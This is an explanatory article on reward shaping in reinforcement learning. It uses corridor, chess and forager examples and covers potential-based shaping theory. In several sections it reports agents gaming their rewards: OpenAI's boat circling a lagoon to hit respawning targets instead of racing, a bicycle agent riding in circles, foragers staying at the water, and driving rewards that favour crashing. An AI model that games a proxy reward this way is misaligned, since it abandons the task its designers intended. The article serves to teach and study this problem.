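# Does rewarding the states humans value make an agent complete tasks as a human would?

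## Reward, value and the hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and the system's designers decide what earns it. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. The simplest choice is to reward only the final result, such as a won game. Designers often also reward situations that tend to lead to that result, because a program that receives some reward along the way usually learns sooner. However, rewarding these situations doesn't guarantee that the program will go on to achieve the result.

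### Agents, rewards and returns

The *agent* is the learning program, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard, and the agent picks an *action*, such as a move. The environment then changes to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives its reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy, making an action more likely when more reward than usual has followed it.

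What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the total reward it collects over time. Later rewards often count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by ten steps is worth about 0.35. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

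Unlike a game of chess, running a power station has no planned end. For tasks that continue indefinitely, researchers can drop the discount factor and rank policies by *average reward*, the long-run reward per step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which states the hypothesis examined here, ranks policies this way.

The *true reward* is the number per step that expresses what the human wants for its own sake, and the *proxy reward* is the one the agent trains on. The two may differ because the designer made a mistake or added something on purpose.

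### Value and advantage in a corridor

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, with a goal beyond D. At each step it can stay where it is or move one square left or right, except that a wall blocks it from moving left from A. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9.

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy, usually the best one. Here the best policy is to walk right. The next step from D earns the reward of 1, so D has value 1. From C the same reward comes one step later and shrinks once, to 0.9. From B it shrinks twice, to 0.81, and from A three times, to 0.729. One can also calculate these values backwards from the goal, which has value 0 because the task ends there. The value of each other square is the reward for the next step plus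 0.9 times the value of the square that step leads to.

The *advantage* of an action is the change in expected return if the agent takes that action once instead of the best one and acts well afterwards. The best action has an advantage of 0, and a worse one has a negative advantage. Suppose the agent at B steps left to A, where the value is 0.729. That value is discounted by 0.9 for the extra step, so stepping left has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656. The best action at B has an expected return of 0.81, so the advantage of stepping left is 0.656 − 0.81, or −0.154.

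| Square | Reward for stepping right | Value | Advantage of stepping right | Advantage of staying | Advantage of stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 | no such move |
| B | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.081 | −0.154 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.171 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.19 |

The reward column is zero at every step except the last. The value column is nonzero at every step, because the earlier steps lead to the final reward.

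Unlike reward, value is also a forecast of future reward, so it depends on the agent's policy. If the policy were to stay put forever, every square would have value 0, even though the reward would be in the same place. A person's forecast also depends on what they believe about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, treat human value estimates as beliefs of this kind and allow them to be wrong.

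The corridor can also represent a continuing task if one further step takes the agent from the goal back to A. A lap then takes five steps and earns 1, so the average reward is 0.2 per step. An agent that wastes one step in every lap averages one sixth. Because the rewards never end, a plain sum would be infinite in every state. Marklund and colleagues therefore define value by subtracting the best long-run average from each reward and adding up the results. Defined this way, value still rises by 0.2 with each square from A to D, without any discounting.

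### Why rare rewards slow learning

An agent that knows nothing about the four-square corridor moves at random and soon reaches the goal. Suppose instead that the corridor is twenty squares long, the agent can only step left or right, and each step left sends it back to the start. An agent that moves at random then needs twenty steps right in a row, which happens about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt earns 0 and doesn't show which steps were good. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, say that random exploration takes exponentially long for this sort of reason. Cleverer methods give the agent a bonus for visiting states it has seldom seen, but in the worst case they still have to visit every state at least once. A designer who knows something about the task can reduce the exploration needed by adding hints to the reward. This extra reward is called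 *shaping reward*, and Gupta and colleagues say practitioners often prefer it to dedicated exploration methods.

It is less clear which kind of rarity slows learning. A reward can be rare because few actions earn it, or because it comes only after a long run of actions. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated the two in a mathematical model of an agent that learns to pursue a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the distance between the agent's first attempts and the target, and with the number of dimensions in which it moved. It did not grow with the number of time steps. Late reward only added a short phase in which the agent straightened its path after learning to hit the target. But their agent commits to all its moves at the outset, so it is a poor guide to tasks in which each decision depends on the outcome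 of the last. These include the tasks now given to language-model agents, which run from ten to more than a hundred turns according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on such agents, describes a single reward at the end as growing sparser and noisier per step as the task lengthens. Shaping could help with either kind of rarity because it rewards more actions, and rewards some of them earlier.

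### Means and ends

Chess illustrates the difference between reward and value. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) defines the true reward as 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other. Capturing the opponent's queen earns no reward, but it has value because it can make winning more likely. If the capture raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, ignoring draws, the value of the position rises from 0 to 0.8. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a person whose only goal is winning may still regularly choose lines of play that capture the queen.

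Philosophers have long distinguished *terminal goals*, which are wanted for themselves, from *instrumental goals*, which are wanted only as a means to them. Marklund and colleagues open their paper with an example in which an AI assistant sees Alice pick vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it would do better to look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, so the assistant can't infer her reason from the choice alone. Someone can also want a thing both for itself and as a means to something else, like the person in *Intrinsic values*, a teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, who wants a dog for its own sake and also for company.

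People usually distinguish means from ends without effort when they act on their own plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, notes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. The trip is valuable only as a way to get the chocolate. An agent that earns a fixed reward for arriving at the supermarket would still have a reason to go.

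Designers deliberately give fixed rewards of this sort. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in the university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, call them breadcrumbs and give a set for chess, with 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen, on top of the 1 for winning. They warn that breadcrumbs can change which behaviour is best. Marklund and colleagues use the term *conflation* of reward and value for the general pattern, in which a state receives reward because good things are likely to follow from it.

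### The hypothesis

Marklund and colleagues consider the hypothesis, which they do not credit to anyone in particular, that conflating instrumental and terminal goals does little harm. On this hypothesis, treating instrumental goals as terminal produces a shaped reward that "incentivizes the agent to complete tasks as a human would", because the agent is "rewarded for being in states to which the human ascribes value". Van Roy puts it a little differently in his lecture notes, saying that the reward simply encourages the policies that people found desirable when they wrote it.

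There are good reasons to think the idea could work. In the corridor, a person who wants to reach the goal moves at every step to a square of higher value, so the human's value estimates trace the human's route. A reward built from those estimates carries information about how to do the task that a single reward of 1 at the end does not. In the extended version of their paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) mention the view that evolution did something similar: it hardwired desires for food and play, which bear only indirectly on genetic fitness, because such desires speed up learning. There is also practical support from robotics, where *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites several successes with denser rewards that engineers wrote by hand.

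A theorem by Gupta and colleagues gives limited support to the same side. They gave an agent a rough estimate of the value of each state and proved that it could learn with far less experience, provided that the true value was never more than a known multiple of the estimate. For example, if the agent starts in the middle of a maze, a good estimate spares it from exploring the half that does not contain the goal. They used the estimate to scale the bonuses for exploring, which fade as the agent gains experience, and to cap the agent's own value forecasts, rather than adding it permanently to the reward. The proof therefore shows that value estimates contain useful guidance, but it does not cover an agent that keeps receiving them as reward.

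The argument for the hypothesis has a gap here. A person passes through D because the goal lies beyond it. An agent rewarded for being in D has a reason to be there, but whether it also has a reason to leave depends on the size of the rewards and on what comes after D. Marklund and colleagues refute the hypothesis, which is a claim about all environments, with a three-state environment in which the agent does as badly as possible. This counterexample does not establish how often the hypothesis fails in practice or which of its parts fails, and the parts can fail separately.

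One part is completion, which means that the agent finishes the task, as measured by the true reward regardless of the proxy reward. Another is manner, which means that the agent finishes the task the way a human would, as checked by comparing their routes. The breadcrumbs show how an agent can complete the task but fail on manner. A player who gives checkmate early without capturing anything earns 1, while a player who collects eight pawns, two bishops and the queen before giving checkmate earns 2.7. Both win, but a strong human player with an early checkmate available would play it. Failing on manner is not necessarily a fault, since an agent may find a better route than any a human would have taken.

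The third part is speed, meaning that the agent learns sooner than it would from the true reward alone. The hypothesis does not mention speed, but designers shape rewards in order to speed up learning. Speed is also the easiest of the three parts to mistake for the others. A rapid rise in proxy reward shows that the agent is learning something, but only the true reward can show whether it is learning the task.

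### Three uses of a value estimate

In the hypothesis, the agent gets reward for *being* in a state. A designer who has a person's value estimates can also use them in other ways, and the corridor is enough to show how these uses differ.

The designer can *reward the agent for being in a state*. The agent then receives the value of its square at every step it spends there, so it gets 0.81 for each step in B and 0.9 for each step in C, even if it stays put. Marklund and colleagues are referring to this use of value when they write about conflation.

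The designer can instead reward the change in value between one state and the next. In the simplest version, the reward is 0.09 for moving from B to C, −0.09 for moving back and 0 for standing still. Potential-based shaping, the best-known form, multiplies the new value by γ before subtracting the old one. The idea has also been applied to language models. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training them for long tasks, cites work by Setlur and colleagues that rewards a step of reasoning by how much it changes the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer.

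The designer can instead use the estimate as a *score for the next action*. The agent then picks the action with the highest score. At B it steps right, because the human expects 0.81 from stepping right, 0.729 from staying and 0.656 from stepping left. Advantages would work equally well as scores because they rank the options in the same order. After each action, the agent compares the options in its new state and does not add up scores over time.

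## Rewards written by hand: a bicycle, a boat race and a simulated forager

Two well-known rewards written by hand, one for a simulated bicycle and one for a boat-racing game, led agents to travel in circles. A simulated animal searching for food did better when its reward also depended on whether it was thirsty.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn to stay upright and steer towards the goal at the same time.

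*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that learned to stay upright on a bicycle when its only reward for balancing was a penalty for falling over. At each step it received measurements of the bicycle's lean and of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could ride for 1,000 seconds. The agent learned that leaning too far was bad only from the falls that followed. Randløv gives the similar example of an agent that runs a factory machine and has no reason to care about its temperature in itself, but learns that very high temperatures lead to penalties.

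A fall comes soon after the mistake that caused it, but a goal 1,000 metres away is much harder to find by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for moving towards the goal. At first they did not penalise the agent for moving away again, and it learned to ride the bicycle in circles.

To see why, take a made-up example in which the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer but loses nothing for getting further away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer during half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half, so each lap earns 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 in total. After 17 laps the circling agent has earned 1,020, and it can carry on. A loop like this, which returns the agent to its starting point with a net gain in reward, is called a *positive cycle*. A skilled rider could earn even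 more by riding most of the way and circling there, but it would have no reason to arrive unless arriving earned a large bonus. A beginner has another reason to circle, because a bicycle is physically stable on a circle of the right size.

The obvious fix is to subtract 1 for every metre the agent moves away from the goal. Each lap then earns 0, while the direct ride still earns 1,000. Potential-based shaping generalises this fix. A person who values being close to the goal would also count moving away as a loss, but the original reward left this out.

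In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox considers another reward for an agent on a grid, which gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. Circling then lowers the agent's total reward. But the designer has to know in advance which steps lead to the goal, and if someone moves the goal, the agent will still be penalized for steps that don't lead to the old location.

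Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their agent to ride to the goal. About twenty years later, other researchers used newer learning algorithms to solve a similar task without any shaping, so the hint helped the learning methods of 1998, but the task itself did not require it.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI trained its agent on the score, assuming that a high-scoring agent would finish the race.

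The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It failed completely at the task, but its score, the proxy reward, was on average 20% higher than that of human players and higher than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

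The agent could keep scoring by looping because the targets reappeared. If each target had counted only once, the agent would have had to leave the lagoon to score more. The breadcrumbs for chess that Abel and Herrmann describe have this limit because a captured queen stays off the board, though a chess agent might still waste time on captures or even lose a game because of them.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed which behaviour was best. This describes their effect fairly, though the targets were already part of the game and OpenAI had not added them as a hint. OpenAI thinks the vast majority of human players would try to finish the course. For people, then, hitting targets and finishing usually go together, so it was reasonable to expect the score to measure both. But the agent was rewarded for hitting targets whether or not it finished. To make it aim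 to finish, OpenAI suggested training it to imitate human players or adding a small amount of human feedback.

### Cars that crash halfway

An agent can also earn too much reward for steps toward a goal without going in circles. Knox's slides compare two drives by a self-driving car. In one, the car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress, then crashes and loses 1. In the other, it stays parked and earns 0. The first drive has a return of 3, so this reward ranks it above staying parked.

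Knox and several colleagues ran the same check on rewards from published research on autonomous driving. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. An agent trained on one of these wouldn't normally aim to crash, since arriving would bring an even higher return. But if it couldn't drive safely, it could get a higher return by setting out than by staying parked. In the bicycle example, penalizing movement away from the goal can cancel the reward for a lap that ends where it began. That doesn't help here, because the car never moves away from its destination, so it keeps the reward for the distance it covered before crashing.

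Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers, and 13 of them used shaping. They studied eight of the 13 in detail. Only two acknowledged the shaping, and none described which part of the reward was a hint and which was the true reward.

### The forager

In these cases a reward for means did harm. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached the matter from the other side. They measured an agent's success by a true reward, or "fitness", and then looked for whichever proxy reward led the agent to the most success:

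best proxy reward = the reward r for which an agent that learns from r collects the most true reward on average

No proxy could beat the true reward in this contest if the agent learned instantly and planned perfectly, but whether a proxy can beat it when the agent has limits depends on the agent.

The test case was a simulated animal on a small grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. At each step the animal can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step and lasts until the animal drinks. The true reward is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, so water matters only because the animal can't eat when thirsty.

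Singh and colleagues searched by brute force through rewards that give one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best they found was:

- −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty
- −0.01 when it is hungry but not thirsty
- 1.0 when it is fed but thirsty
- 0.5 when it is fed and not thirsty

A hungry agent therefore gains 0.04 per step by drinking, although drinking has no true reward. Under the true reward, an agent that has never eaten has received 0 at every step, whether or not it drank. Before it learns anything, it has to find the water, drink, reach the food before it gets thirsty again and then choose to eat, all by accident. With the proxy, the reward changes as soon as it drinks, so it soon learns to drink when thirsty. It then spends more of its time able to eat, so more of its chance visits to the food end in a meal, and it can learn the rest from those meals. Learning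 quickly matters because every hungry step lowers the agent's total.

An agent with short foresight also needs a reward that comes as soon as it drinks. With γ at 0.5, it gives a meal nine steps away a weight of 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, so it learns almost nothing about the use of water from meals at that distance.

Among hand-written rewards, this is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the agent receives reward for a means and achieves more of the end. But Singh and colleagues chose the numbers for their effect on the agent's behaviour, not for how well they described the states, and a person writing down how valuable each state is would choose different ones. A hungry agent that has just drunk is in a promising position, yet it still loses 0.01 per step, so it has no reason to stay at the water. Being fed and not thirsty is more valuable than being fed but thirsty, because the agent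 can go on eating, yet the search gave the first state half the reward of the second.

### Thirty experts try the same task

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave a 200-step version of this task to 30 people from four US universities. Most were PhD students, and all had training or research experience in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. They could train agents, look at the results and try again. Those whose agents finished in the top ten would receive a $10 bonus.

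All the available algorithms could learn from the true reward alone, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared how much the agent ate under that policy with how much it ate under the best policy for the true reward. This test leaves out learning difficulties, so a reward fails only if an agent that maximises it perfectly eats too little. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were on adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were on opposite corners.

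Distance matters because the agent can get thirsty on the way. On the smaller of the two grids, the trip from water to food took 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. With a 10% chance of thirst at each step, the agent completes a 3-step trip without getting thirsty about 73% of the time and a 9-step trip about 39% of the time. When the trip often fails, even a moderate reward for being at the water can make staying there worth more than going for food.

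Most of the experts reasoned roughly as the hypothesis recommends. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of them weighed up how good each state was and assigned rewards to match. Participant 25, for example, decided that being fed and not thirsty was best, that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, and that having both was worst. These were the resulting numbers, next to those of another participant and of the search:

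| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Search by Singh and colleagues | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best policy for Participant 25's reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. This earns 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the other, or roughly 0.17 per step. If the agent sets out for distant food, it will often get thirsty on the way, and then every step back earns −1. Like the boat that circles in the lagoon instead of finishing the race, the agent at the water keeps collecting reward while it stays hungry.

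Participant 23 said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. The reward they submitted still gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were far apart. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues conclude that neglecting this was the main cause of the invalid rewards.

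The study covers one small task and an hour's work, and its conclusion about causes is based on what participants said, not on an experiment that changed how they reasoned. Still, it tests the hypothesis almost directly. The participants knew the field and rewarded states according to how good they thought those states were. When the layout was hard, more than half wrote a reward that specified a different task.

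### Rewards that suit only one learner

If the best proxy reward depends on an agent's limits, as Singh and colleagues' definition implies, a reward that helps one agent may not help another. Booth and colleagues tested this by training agents on 5,196 rewards for the forager and ranking the rewards by how much the agents ate. They then changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

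Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One reward, which gave 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty, worked well with the DDQN algorithm but badly with A2C. Over 5,000 episodes of 200 steps, agents trained with DDQN spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger, and those trained with A2C spent 107. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the gap was so large. When they repeated the test with more agents, the averages were about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

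The experts had the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant 20's first reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger under DDQN, and the one submitted led to 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. The label may not fit every case. The researchers discarded each participant's own algorithm and settings before the comparison, so the 15 may include both people who tuned a reward to their own agent and people who chose the worse of two rewards.

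### Sutton and Barto's advice

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise against rewarding subgoals. They write that the reward should communicate what the designer wants, "not how you want it achieved". *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the textbook, gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for captures and may pursue them even if it loses the game.

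Sutton and Barto, according to Knox, would put knowledge about how to do a task into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. For the forager, a designer could give states in which the agent is not thirsty a high initial estimate. Experience would lower that estimate if no meals followed, whereas a reward for not being thirsty would stay the same however long the agent went without food.

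Following the advice can make the forager perform worse, because an agent with little time or foresight can eat more if it is also rewarded for drinking. Barto is an author of both the advice and the forager study. Sutton and Barto also depart from the advice in one of their textbook's algorithms, which adds a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration.

The true reward did better in the later experiments. When Booth and colleagues trained agents with γ at 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards gave −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for being fed, whether or not the agent was thirsty, so it contained no hint about water. In a task of fixed length, this reward is equivalent to the true one, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which policies are best. The small penalty may have encouraged the agent to explore by making actions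 it had already tried look worse than untried ones. In a separate comparison of 107 rewards that the experts had written, the true reward came out best for two of the four algorithms, A2C and PPO.

Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two rewards, one to state the task and one that can be adjusted to help a particular agent learn. Singh and colleagues had done this in their search, letting the agent learn from a reward that included thirst but judging that reward only by how much the agent ate.

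## Potential-based shaping: paying for the change in value

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add hints to a reward without creating positive cycles like the bicycle's. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential*, and rewards the agent at each step for the change in potential. Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward never changes which policies are best. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, but according to Parr (2024), in the university slides *Shaping*, everybody changed how they shaped rewards after the 1999 paper came out.

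### The formula

The shaping reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ (phi) is the potential and γ is the agent's own discount factor. The agent receives F on top of the true reward.

A designer can choose any potential, and the natural choice is an estimate, even a crude one, of how valuable each state is. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, describes a grid on which each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues estimated the value of each square as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8, or roughly minus the number of steps still needed. They also tried a potential half that size.

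### The corridor, rewarded both ways

In the corridor from the first section, squares A, B, C and D have values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, entering the goal beyond D earns 1, and γ is 0.9. Suppose a designer adds a reward equal to the value of each square the agent enters. From D, the agent can enter the goal, earn 1 and end the task. Or it can step back to C for 0.9, return to D for 1, and repeat this forever:

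0.9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 0.9 + 0.9³ × 1 + … = 1.8 / 0.19 ≈ 9.5

Moving back and forth between C and D is therefore worth more than nine times as much as finishing. If the designer also rewards the agent for standing still, it does even better by staying in D, where it earns 1 at every step, for a total of 10.

Suppose the designer uses the same values as potentials, with 0 for the goal because nothing follows it. Stepping back from D to C earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Returning to D earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Entering the goal earns a true reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −1, for a total of 0.

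| Step | True reward | Total if the agent is rewarded for the value of its new square | Total if it is rewarded for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C to D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D to goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.729 | −0.154 |
| D to C | 0 | 0.9 | −0.19 |
| Staying in D | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

The numbers in the last column equal the advantages calculated in the first section, because each is the true reward plus γ times the value of the next square, minus the value of the current one. When outcomes are random, this holds on average. An agent with these rewards could find the best policy by looking one step ahead.

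To get rewards this convenient, the designer has to know the exact value of every state under the best policy, which amounts to already knowing the solution. With any other potential, the reward for a step no longer equals its advantage, but the best policy stays the same.

The γ in the formula matters, although Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out. Without it, standing still in D earns 0 at every step and entering the goal earns 0 in total, so the agent has no reason to finish. If the designer then doubled all the potentials, entering the goal would earn −1 and standing still would be the better choice. With γ, each step spent waiting in D earns a negative reward.

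### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted shaping rewards along it add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so does every later pair. After N steps, what remains is

γᴺΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

where sₙ is the state reached at step N. If γ is below 1 and the potentials have some upper and lower limit, the first term shrinks towards zero as the path goes on. Over an endless path, the shaping rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did on the way:

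shaped return = true return − Φ(s₀)

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the returns of any two policies that start in the same state, so the better one stays better by the same margin. From D, the true return is 1 for finishing and 0 for shuttling. With shaping, finishing returns 0 and shuttling loses 0.19 per round trip, for a total of −1, so the gap is still 1.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with energy in physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the start and end, not on the path between them. Single steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*), but the agent can't raise its total by going round the loop.

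The equation holds for every policy, including suboptimal ones. Klassen concludes that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the true one, which matters because few agents learn a perfect policy. A similar argument applies when policies are ranked by average reward per step. Without discounting, the shaping rewards over n steps add up to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). This sum stays within fixed limits however long the agent runs, so its average per step goes to zero.

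### Other hints are safe only in some environments

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. A shaping reward that does not have this form may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the formal description of an environment and its rewards). Parr explains that for any such shaping reward, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

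The corridor example helps explain why. A designer can make a reward for being in a square harmless by making it small. At a twentieth of the original size, standing in D forever earns 0.5 in total and finishing earns 1, so the agent finishes. But suppose the goal turns out to be ten squares further on, and the designer, not knowing this, has attached no reward to the extra squares. From D, finishing is now worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stays in D. With potential-based shaping and the same mistaken values, the agent would still walk on, because it loses 1 in total whether it leaves D or stays there forever, and only by leaving can it earn the 0.35 for finishing.

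Jenner and colleagues showed that even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, such as walking through a wall, the potential form remains the only kind of added reward that is always safe, as long as the agent might be able to choose among the remaining moves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers a designer who knows exactly how the environment behaves. For a single known task, a wider range of changes to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, including the scaled-down reward in the original corridor. However, a designer who knows an environment that well may not need trial and error to find a good policy.

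### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Many agents keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the return that follows from each action in each state. After every step, a Q-learning agent moves one entry part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the state it has reached. The table needs starting values, and designers often use zeros.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such agents. One starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives shaping rewards. The other receives only the true reward, but each of its Q-values starts at the potential of the corresponding state. Wiewiora proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, their Q-values always change by the same amounts.

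Suppose both agents step back from D to C, and each moves its estimate halfway to the new figure. The shaped agent's estimate was 0 and it got −0.19, so its estimate falls by 0.095. The other agent's estimate was 1. It received no reward and reached a state worth 0.9, which discounts to 0.81. That is also 0.19 below its estimate, so its estimate falls by 0.095 too. The tables still differ by the potential of each state, but that difference is the same for every action in the state, so an agent that chooses by comparing actions will choose the same way with either table. This covers the usual rules, such as taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally trying a random one.

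For these agents, potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as following Sutton and Barto's advice about initial value estimates. The designer's opinion that D is a good place to be serves only as a first guess, which the agent corrects through experience. Wiewiora suggests that a designer whose agent uses a table should fill in the starting values and leave the reward alone.

Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for agents that store their estimates in a neural network, where correcting one estimate also shifts others, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

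### What is left of the hypothesis

The proof holds for any potential, so the set of best policies stays the same however inaccurate the potential is. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which obtains its potentials from an AI model that interprets images, relies on this. Suppose someone wrongly believes that B is the best square in the corridor and gives it a potential of 5, with 0 for all the others. An agent that steps from A to B earns 4.5. If it then moves on to C, it loses 5, which discounts to 4.5. If it stays in B instead, it loses 0.5 at every step, and these losses, once discounted, also add up to 4.5 in the end. The mistake may waste the agent's time at first, but it gives the agent no lasting reason to stay in B.

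Good and bad estimates of the states' values lead to the same best policies, so the human's judgement of the states can change how fast the agent learns but not what it does once it has learned the task fully. Of the three parts of the hypothesis, the shaping reward can therefore affect only speed, while completion and manner depend on the true reward.

This is a serious limitation when the designer cares how the agent completes a task. Suppose an office robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel. The shortest route takes four steps and goes through a room where people are holding a meeting. A person would walk around the room, which takes six steps. If the designer uses the person's view of each place as a potential, the meeting room has a low potential. The robot loses reward when it enters the room and, after discounting, gets it all back when it leaves. With a discount factor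 of 0.9, going through the meeting is still worth 0.729 and going around it 0.59, so a robot that has learned the task goes through. To change this, the designer has to add a penalty for disturbing a meeting to the true reward.

Potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that is safe in every environment, but a human's value estimates added this way do not change which behaviour is optimal. The agent might still learn the human's route if two routes are equally good or if training stops early, because the estimates affect what it tries first, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

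### Where an attempt ends

The proof for endless paths relies on the leftover term, γᴺΦ(sₙ), shrinking to zero. If an attempt ends after N steps, the term remains, and its size depends on where the agent stopped. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. An agent one step away from both, in a state with potential 0, gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the state with no true reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and in practice γ is nearly always higher.

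Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends, whether the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time. This cancels everything the agent gained from rising potentials along the way. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts where the agent only passes through it.

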